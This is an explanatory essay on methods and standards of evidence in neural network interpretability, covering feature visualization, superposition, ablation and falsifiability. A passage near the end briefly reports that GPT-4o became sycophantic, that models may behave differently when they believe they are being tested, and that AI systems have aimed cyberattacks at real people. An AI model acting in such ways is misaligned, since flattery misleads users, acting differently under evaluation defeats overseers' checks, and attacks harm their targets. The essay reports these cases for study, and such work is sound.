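# Falsifiable hypotheses and the choice of examples in neural network interpretability research

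## What do researchers look at inside a neural network, and what do they claim?

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure tunes on examples. Nobody can tell by reading the weights why the program labels one photograph "beagle" and another "bus". Interpretability researchers try to find out by measuring the quantities that pass through the network, altering them, and searching for the inputs that make them large.

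Much published interpretability research presents a few pictures or snippets of text beside a claim such as "this is a dog detector". In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) objected that the field relied too much on the intuitions such examples produce. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying a network much as a biologist studies an organism, and making claims that evidence could overturn. Both positions depend on what the examples are and how researchers obtain them.

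### A small image classifier

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is small by present standards, and interpretability researchers often study it. It takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.2 million training images. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the last of which produces the probabilities. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes these layers in detail.

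Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + b)$$

The result, $a$, is the unit's activation, the number it outputs for a given input. In a convolutional layer, the same small set of weights slides across the picture and produces a grid of activations called a channel, with one activation per position. In AlexNet's first layer, the weights cover a window of 11 by 11 pixels that moves four pixels at a time. That layer has 96 channels, and the fifth has 256. "Unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel. For a channel, researchers often keep only the largest value in the grid.

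Training sets the weights, which start out random. A program repeatedly feeds in labelled photographs, compares the network's outputs with the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This procedure doesn't specify what any unit between the input and the output should respond to. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a network trained on photographs labelled by kind of scene, such as "hangar" and "runway". "Airplane" was not one of the labels, but unit 150 in the last convolutional layer responds far more strongly to airplanes than to other objects.

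A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. AlexNet's sixth layer has 4,096 units, so its space has 4,096 dimensions. A direction is any weighted combination of units, and its activation is the weighted sum of theirs, such as 0.6 times one unit's activation plus 0.8 times another's. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that researchers say a unit or direction responds to. The term is hard to define, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but committed firmly to none.

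### Two sources of examples

The simplest way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a dataset through the network, record the unit's activation for every item, and look at the items with the highest activations, called the unit's top-activating examples. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note that researchers commonly show nine images, and they describe two problems with the method. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, a researcher cannot tell from that picture alone whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. A unit may also respond to several kinds of thing while its top nine images show only one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such examples are correlational, since what accompanies a high activation may not be what causes it.

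Feature visualization makes a new image instead. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under the name activation maximization. They saw no need to restrict the search to images that happen to be in a dataset, and looked for the input with the highest activation among all possible inputs. They held the overall size of the pixel values fixed, since otherwise the search could raise the activation merely by making the numbers bigger. Later work usually replaces that constraint with a penalty, as in the version that *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives:

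$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for it. The regularizer $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The image $x^{*}$ maximizes the activation minus the weighted penalty.

No one can solve this equation directly, so the computer climbs towards an answer. It starts from an image of random noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the score. That list of slopes is the gradient. The computer moves every pixel a small step in the improving direction and then repeats the calculation on the new image:

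$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} - \lambda\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size. This closely resembles training, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, except that the weights stay frozen and the image changes. The climb can end on a local peak, so the starting noise may matter. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit. On handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide, most starts led to roughly the same pattern; on patches 20 pixels wide they no longer did.

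With $\lambda$ at zero, the method produces something close to static. Nguyen and colleagues print one such image, which a network classifies as "bell pepper" although no person would see a pepper in it. Researchers therefore use a regularizer, and there are many to choose from. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes speckle and favours smooth areas. It also penalizes real edges, as *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, acknowledges. Another approach shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step, which suppresses patterns that work only in one exact position. This regularizes the image by changing the procedure rather than adding a term to the formula. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) still uses both techniques, now on an image generator. A stronger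 option confines the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can draw. The results look the most lifelike, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the second network.

$R$ and $\lambda$ express the researcher's idea of what an image ought to look like, and neither comes from the network. When a visualization looks natural, that is partly because the researcher chose them to make it so. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the results of seven methods for the same output units, the pictures differed visibly in colour and structure. Real images avoid this problem, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in current vision models: a finite dataset may contain only images that activate the feature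 weakly, while optimization reaches high activations with images unlike anything in nature.

Researchers must also choose which units to show. Examples are hand-picked when researchers choose them for clarity or interest, rather than at random or by including all of them. *Feature Visualization* labels one of its sets of pictures as hand-picked, and its appendix shows every channel of the network.

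### When a unit and a feature do not match

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that no subtle shared property explains this, because feature visualizations of the unit contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts.

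Superposition is the leading explanation. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and a network may use these to store extra features. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another. In a regular pentagon, a feature switched on at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. Rare features seldom occur together, so this interference seldom does much harm. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks.

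A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network used to separate such features. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero for any given input. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few that remain, using a learned dictionary with one direction for each entry in the list. Each direction is a candidate feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model and, according to Anthropic's summary page for the paper, extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. The rebuilding is imperfect, and Sharkey and colleagues note that the dictionary depends on its training data.

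A circuit is a subgraph of a network, made of features and the weights between them, that researchers say carries out a computation. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced a car unit back to earlier units for windows and wheels. Because of the weights, the car unit responds most strongly to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated a unit that responds to beds, in a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15% and on youth hostels by 23%.

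### Four claims about one unit

Suppose a researcher shows nine dog photographs that strongly activate some unit. At least four different claims might follow, each stronger than the one before:

1. Dogs activate it strongly.
2. It responds only to dogs.
3. The network uses it to recognise dogs.
4. Units like it are how the network works.

Each claim needs different evidence, and the nine photographs bear directly only on the claim that dogs activate the unit strongly. A random sample would test even that claim better than the nine images that activate the unit most. Bau and colleagues tested their airplane unit on 1,000 randomly sampled airplane images and 1,000 images of other things, and the unit's activations separated the two groups well.

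To show that a unit responds only to dogs, a researcher has to check how it responds to everything else, including pictures that activate it moderately. For example, a simple threshold on the airplane unit's activation picks out airplanes in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it. Suppose both shares are 85.6%. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 categories, two of which are airplanes. The unit would then pass the threshold for about 86 of the 100 airplanes and about 7,200 of the 49,900 other pictures. This would be strong evidence that the unit prefers airplanes, but no evidence that it responds only to them.

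Gale and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. An earlier method had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most shared a label. Gale and colleagues counted misses and false alarms over the full image set and found that even the most selective units did poorly on one or both. They concluded that such networks contain no object detectors in their hidden layers. This standard is probably too strict for units that detect dogs. ImageNet has around a hundred categories for breeds and none for dogs in general, so if a perfect dog detector were scored against "beagle", its response to every poodle would count as a false alarm.

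No collection of inputs can show whether the network uses the unit to recognise dogs, because that depends on what happens downstream of the unit. The natural test is ablation, or removing the unit. If the network does use it, the damage should fall mainly on dogs and exceed the damage from removing units at random. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison with groups of units. Removing the five most informative units for a category reduced accuracy on that category by about 28%, while removing random units had almost no effect. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more sceptical of such results, since the average loss from removing units was only around 8%, even for the affected category. A unit can also pass this test but fail the previous one. The cat-and-car unit, for example, might well help the network to recognise cats.

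The claim that a network works through understandable units is about the whole population of units, so hand-picked examples can't establish it. Testing it requires a random or complete sample, and some account of how much of the network's behaviour the understandable units explain. Bau and colleagues came closer to this than most. For each of 365 scene categories, they removed the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units, and accuracy at distinguishing that category from the rest fell to an average of 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6%. But they had selected the 20 units for their importance, not for being understandable. Keeping only the 20 units most important for ski resorts also cut accuracy across all categories to 2.1%, so we can infer little about the other categories from a short list of units that works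 for one.

The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, so that a test could show it to be wrong. On that view, examples that fit a claim give it little support unless there was a real chance of finding one that contradicted it.

A null hypothesis is the default explanation that a researcher tries to reject, for instance that a unit responds no more strongly to dogs than to other animals. The researcher calculates how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true, and rejects it only if such results would be rare.

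## Can a trained network be studied as a natural phenomenon?

Biologists routinely test hypotheses about organisms that nobody designed. In 2020, interpretability researchers had no agreed way of telling good work from bad. Olah and colleagues suggested that they test hypotheses about neural networks as biologists do, and require their claims to be falsifiable.

### Networks as organisms

Olah and colleagues described the field in terms taken from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which distinguishes normal science from extraordinary science. In normal science, researchers share a paradigm, so they agree on what they are studying, which methods to use and what counts as a good result, and they work on solving puzzles. In extraordinary science, researchers lack a shared paradigm, either because the field never had one or because a crisis has weakened it, and they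 struggle to be productive. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability closely fitted the second description. They quote the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "I don't think we even have the right definitions."

Researchers with a background in deep learning tended to want to judge interpretability research by benchmarks, which score every method on the same task. Those from human-computer interaction preferred user studies, which measure whether an explanation helps people do something, such as predict the network's mistakes. Both approaches test whether a method is useful, but they don't directly test whether the researcher's account of the network is true. A simplified explanation could help people predict mistakes while being wrong about what happens inside the network.

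Olah and colleagues suspected that researchers had settled for usefulness because it is hard to say anything both true and interesting about a whole network. They instead studied circuits, smaller parts of a network that may contain fewer than a dozen features. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. However, a statement about a circuit covers very little of what the network does. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about the whole network down into statements about circuits.

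The researchers' best example is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1. They claimed that these units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation. To check whether straight lines or sharp corners would activate the units just as well, they drew artificial curves, lines and corners. Only curves near the expected orientation produced a strong response. When they rotated photographs that activated one unit, its activation fell and that of the next unit in the family rose. They also built a replacement circuit, setting all its weights by hand from their understanding of the original, and it behaved much like the original. They concede that some other, rare stimulus might still activate the units. Curves are also a favourable case because anyone can draw one, whereas the same tests take far more work for a dog's head.

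Kuhn's view of science fits awkwardly with a research programme built on falsifiability. He argued that scientists in a settled field rarely drop a theory because an observation contradicts it; they usually treat the contradiction as another puzzle. On his account, a field acquires its paradigm when someone produces an achievement that others want to build on, and no rule about testing can guarantee that. Falsifiability and paradigms are compatible only if researchers use falsifiability to test individual claims and the paradigm to decide which claims are worth making.

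Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether a trained network can be studied as a natural phenomenon, and even about what their objects of study should be. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the company Goodfire, called for "rapid normal science on the network itself" in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that drew wide attention in October 2026. The essay contrasts this with studying the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts. Reactions to it were also divided. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. The same summary cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

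Olah and colleagues also sensed some anxiety among their peers that interpretability was too qualitative to count as science. They answered with the history of the microscope, which by their account languished as a scientific instrument for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells changed biology even though it was a qualitative result.

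This is a fair reply to the view that science begins with numbers, but a weaker defence of pictures in general. Hooke's readers could look at a slice of cork through another lens to see whether the cells were there, and they could test the lens on something whose shape they already knew. Feature visualizations seldom come with checks like these, and their appearance depends partly on the regularizer.

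Hooke's picture also did not show what cells do. Theodor Schwann published a theory of them in 1839, more than 170 years later, and one of its three claims, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues take Schwann as a model for making bold claims at the risk of error, and they followed him by making three of their own, about features, circuits and the recurrence of both across networks. But Schwann's bold claims helped biology only because other biologists could find out which one was false.

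### An artefact with every part on view

A network differs from an organism in some obvious ways. People chose its architecture, training data and training objective. They can also read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly.

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, considered the general problem in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), where he described an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment (its materials and their organisation) and an outer environment (the surroundings in which it works). When an artefact suits its surroundings, an observer can predict much of its behaviour from its purpose while knowing very little about its insides. A bridge, for example, is just a level surface to ordinary traffic, and the properties of its materials become apparent only when it is overloaded.

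The same is true of a good image classifier. If it labels 95% of beagles correctly, its training goal predicts nearly everything it does with them, and many different internal mechanisms would do equally well. Knowing the goal therefore helps researchers decide which mechanisms to look for, but is little evidence that the network contains them. It can even mislead, because a researcher who knows that the network has to recognise dogs will expect to find dog detectors. Simon's bridge is a reason to study the network's errors and its responses to inputs unlike its training data, where rival mechanisms are most likely to behave differently.

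Access to the weights is a more obvious advantage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can measure every quantity in a network precisely and change any quantity at any moment. They compare this to a physicist being able to see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Physicists look for mathematics that describes what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and use observation and experiment to make sense of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that interpretability is a strange natural science whose objects are artificial and abstract.

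Repeating an experiment exactly on a trained network adds little evidence, because the same photographs and weights give the same activations every time, whether the conclusion drawn from them is right or wrong. Biologists usually repeat an experiment with new animals, which protects them from mistaking a fluke for a real effect. Researchers studying a network can get similar protection by using new inputs or a second network trained from different random weights.

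It is also harder to know how far a finding about an artefact will generalise, because its design may change, whereas the electrons physicists study stay the same. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that if every network turned out to have its own features and circuits, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports in an essay that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. What counts as "easily interpretable" is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If the result holds, the scarcity of interpretable neurons, which much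 of the field took for a fact about neural networks, was largely due to one early design.

### Complete data about a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a computer chip to find out whether access to every part of a system leads to an understanding of it.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64; Atari's video game console used a nearly identical version. Another team had already stripped the casing from such a chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and the wiring between them. The reconstruction was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run the original games. The simulation recorded the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.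 Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal. They then applied neuroscientists' methods to the simulated chip. They analysed the wiring, destroyed individual transistors, measured what each transistor's activity correlated with, and looked for patterns across the whole device.

Engineers understand this chip completely, so the results could be checked against a known answer. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using registers (small stores for numbers) and an arithmetic unit. A successful analysis should have led researchers towards that description.

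Jonas and Kording tested whether methods from neuroscience could explain how a microprocessor works, and found that none did. An algorithm that sorted the chip's transistors by their connections found several apparent types, and some of these matched real differences in role. One type, for instance, contained the transistors that hold information from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording judged that the sorting came nowhere near explaining how the chip works.

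The results of destroying transistors were more misleading. The test was whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. At most 385 transistors remain, and removing some of those stopped only one game. The transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong belong to simple components such as adders, which are not specific to that game, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". The pattern would probably not carry over to other games.

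The measurement was sound, and it showed that Donkey Kong needs that transistor to start. The error would be to name a part after the behaviour that is impaired when the part is missing. It would be easy to do the same with the bed unit in AlexNet, although in that case the researchers also knew that pictures of beds activate the unit. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative with simpler behaviours, such as the chip repeating the same arithmetic operation.

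A chip may be an unfair stand-in for a trained network. It has so little redundancy that 44% of its transistors were indispensable to every game, whereas removing the bed unit barely changed AlexNet's overall accuracy. In other respects the chip should have been the easier case, because it is far smaller than a brain or a modern network and engineers organised it into modules that people can understand.

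Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data is not enough for understanding. They still consider it useful, because their simulation depended on having the full wiring diagram. They could tell that their methods had failed because they already knew about registers and adders. The result is sobering for interpretability researchers, who have the same complete access to the networks they study but no known answer to check their findings against. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods first on artificial systems whose workings are already known.

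They also draw a demanding test of understanding from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's essay on whether a biologist could fix a radio. Someone understands a part of a system when they can describe it so accurately that a synthetic replacement would do the same job. The hand-built curve circuit nearly meets that standard, so it is better evidence of understanding than an ablation alone.

### What kind of explanation?

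To specify what researchers should look for, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field concerned with the causal steps inside a network, as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the network. A chatbot also includes software that picks words according to the probabilities the network outputs, and it may run searches or combine several networks. An explanation can therefore be entirely correct about the network without explaining the chatbot's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this a limit of the approach, particularly for groups of interacting AI agents.

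An explanation is "ontic" if it refers to things that exist in the network. "The network prefers simple solutions" might be a useful rule for predicting what the network will do, but it doesn't refer to anything inside it.

A causal-mechanistic explanation describes every step of the process from input to output. Correlations, general laws and statements of purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood, don't do this. Many captions under sets of top-activating examples therefore aren't causal-mechanistic explanations. For example, "dogs activate this unit" reports a correlation, and "this unit is for recognising dogs" states a purpose.

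Finally, the explanation has to be falsifiable in Popper's sense.

An explanation can predict a network's output correctly and still fail to meet these conditions. Suppose one program adds 27 and 15 by adding columns and carrying, and another counts up from 27. Both get 42. An account of the counting program would predict every answer the column program gives, but it would be false as an account of the column program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, a property they call explanatory faithfulness. Errors in the explanation can then be detected at these steps as well as in the output.

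The ontic condition is the hardest to satisfy. Nobody can see features in the weights, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder, for example, assume that only a few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction, and their results depend partly on whether those assumptions are right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and hold that all observation depends on theory to some degree.

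They also rely on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, at least where those algorithms work on new data. They argue that the whole project is intractable without it. It is hard to see what could refute this conjecture, since better methods might always succeed where an attempt to understand a network had failed. The field's guiding assumption therefore doesn't meet the standard of falsifiability that its explanations are supposed to meet. This is a less serious problem than it sounds, because a physicist's confidence that there are laws to discover is no easier to refute.

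Even a researcher who cares only about truth has to ask what an explanation is for, because how precise it needs to be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Guaranteeing that a model will never do something dangerous requires a much more precise explanation than nudging it towards more polite answers.

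### Truth or usefulness

Other researchers would make usefulness the main standard. Stephen Casper argued for this in a 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He complained that researchers often judged methods by whether the results looked right, and tried them mostly on toy problems. An engineer would ask whether a method helps with a practical task, such as finding a flaw in a network. Researchers can test that by planting a flaw and seeing whether the method helps anyone find it.

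Interpretability had little to show by this standard in 2025, as Potts (2025) partly conceded in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts supports the field, and most of the essay answers its critics. Some think that large networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists don't seem daunted. The microprocessor weakens this reply, since it was also closed, deterministic and man-made, and the borrowed methods still failed. People also built networks only in a limited sense, because they wrote the training procedure but not the algorithm it produced.

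Potts has a better answer for critics who think engineers can do without theory, which is that epidemiologists need genetics and structural engineers need models of wind. Potts answers the claim that interpretability has never improved a model with a list of improvements. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for tracing a network's outputs back to parts of the image, which led them to a record-setting ImageNet classifier. But Potts also counts informal, improvised study of how networks behave as interpretability, and with a definition that broad, almost nothing could falsify the claim that interpretability helps.

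Potts wanted a success story from AI safety but conceded that there was none to offer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by adjusting its training and system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit responsible.

Two leading teams have since reorganised their work around practical problems. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team would now work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), choosing those especially well suited to interpretability. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic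 Interpretability*, Nanda recommended testing ideas on tasks that researchers can try on today's models as stand-ins for important safety problems. One influence was Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness that it was being evaluated.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.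 AI systems have also aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Neither decision refutes the view of networks as natural phenomena. Both teams changed what they work on, and a shortage of time is a good reason to do that whatever one thinks about science. Anthropic's team hasn't given up basic science, and some of its new research describes models at other levels of abstraction. That is arguably closer to biology than the original plan was, since zoologists explain migration without describing individual molecules.

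A useful tool still has to produce true statements. An investigator might report that a model behaved well because it believed it was being tested. This is a claim about the inside of the model, and it may be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that produces such claims in plain English. One language model turns a list of activations into a written description, a second turns the description back into activations, and training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activations are close to the originals.

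This procedure doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could contain a false detail and still carry enough information for the second model to perform its task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it helped them diagnose behaviours relevant to safety, the kind of success Potts had found lacking a year earlier. They treated the tool's output as leads and checked their findings by independent methods.

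Interpretability methods in general need such checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so there was no learned mechanism to explain. An engineer who tries a method only on trained networks would not notice this problem.

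Casper's planted flaws also need a comparison. If auditors using a tool find the flaw in eight models out of ten, whether that is a good result depends on how many flaws they find without the tool and how often they report one in a model that has none.

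## What makes a claim about a network falsifiable?

Wording a falsifiable claim about a network is harder than agreeing that such claims should be falsifiable. According to Leavitt and Morcos in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, the main obstacle was that researchers seldom stated a specific hypothesis together with the result they would expect if it were wrong.

They listed four others. Striking pictures make people feel they understand, whether or not the pictures are accurate. Researchers often leave the assumptions behind their methods unchecked, such as the assumption that a single neuron's properties matter to what the network does. Many findings come without numbers, and someone who judges pictures by eye may unintentionally pick out the ones that fit. Finally, researchers who design methods to help people understand networks often don't test with people whether the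 methods help.

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition, which they regard as the source of good hypotheses, but they warn that it can mislead in high-dimensional spaces. Most values drawn from a one-dimensional normal distribution lie close to the centre, but in 1,000 dimensions nearly all of them lie in a thin shell about 32 standard deviations away from it. A layer of AlexNet can have 4,096 dimensions, so mental pictures of ordinary space are a poor guide to it.

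### Four versions of one hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos show how to do better by wording a single idea in four ways, from very weak to strong. The idea is about feature-selective neurons, such as ones that respond mainly to curves.

The very weak version is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". No observation could refute this. If a researcher removed every curve-selective neuron and the network still worked, a defender could answer that other selective neurons were the foundation, or that a foundation doesn't have to be necessary.

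The weak version is that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. Finding none would refute it, but researchers will almost always find some. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and a researcher calls a unit selective if its preference would arise by chance only 1% of the time. About 41 units would then qualify by chance alone. Even if far more than 41 qualify, the network may not use them.

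Existence claims are generally weak because they rule out very little. One example is enough to show that a network contains a curve neuron, but refuting the claim requires checking every unit. Researchers can do that in a network, so the claim is technically falsifiable. Leavitt and Morcos allow that an existence claim can be informative when there was strong evidence against it beforehand.

A good baseline also helps make a claim falsifiable. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) searched 35 trained networks and 20 untrained ones for units selective for faces, bodies or scenes. A unit counted as face-selective if its response to faces exceeded its response to each of five other kinds of image by more than seven times the standard error of the difference. All the trained networks contained selective units,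 and these units remained selective on new images. No untrained network contained selective units for all three categories.

Training produces face-selective units, but the label "face-selective" covers very different behaviour. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared the units with a human brain region that responds most to faces. Across 515 photographs, the region's responses typically correlated at 0.98 between one person and another, after a correction for noise. Even the best network's face-selective units fell 0.32 short of that.

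Leavitt and Morcos's average version of the hypothesis includes a cause and an experiment. If feature selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, ablating feature-selective neurons should lower that accuracy. The hypothesis fails if accuracy stays the same or rises. However, removing almost any working part might lower accuracy slightly, and the prediction doesn't specify how large the drop should be or which images it should affect.

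The claim that a network needs its curve-selective neurons is testable. Removing them should reduce accuracy on images that contain curves, such as pictures of round objects, and the drop should be proportional to how selective the neurons are. It would be evidence against the claim if removing strongly selective neurons reduced accuracy no more than removing weakly selective ones.

Leavitt and Morcos add a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on directions spread across many neurons than on single neurons. This hypothesis fails if removing a curve direction does no more damage than removing single curve neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to the whole field by recommending that researchers treat the choice of what to study, whether neurons, features, circuits or whole populations of units, as a hypothesis.

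The strong version still has two problems. First, Leavitt and Morcos write that it separates necessity from sufficiency, but say elsewhere in the paper that ablating single neurons cannot test sufficiency. To test whether curve neurons are sufficient, a researcher would have to keep them and remove the others. Second, the comparison with directions is slightly unfair. Every neuron is itself a direction, so a search through all directions will usually find one that looks better than the best neuron on the images used for the search, even if the network relies on single neurons. Measuring the damage on fresh images would remove this advantage.

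### Removing selective units

Much of the experimental work has tested something close to the average version. It has mostly concerned class selectivity, which is how far a unit favours one of the labels the network has to assign. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured it with an index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

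Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{rest}$ is its average across all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for beagles and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The index is 0 if a unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed on test images. If selective units are especially important, removing them should do the most damage. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.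 In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, highly selective units were no more important than the rest.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the images that activate a unit most, might be misleading. They also noted that they had not measured selectivity for features, which is a serious limitation. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals, so a perfect animal detector, which outputs 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle, would score only 0.29 on the selectivity index. A unit with a low score may still detect a clear feature.

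A similar dispute arose over language. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a language model on tens of millions of Amazon reviews and found one neuron that strongly predicted whether a review was positive. They called it the sentiment neuron. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested how much sentiment prediction depended on it. They trained three versions of a simple classifier to label reviews as positive or negative from the model's activations, one using all the neurons, one using all but the sentiment neuron, and one using the sentiment neuron alone.

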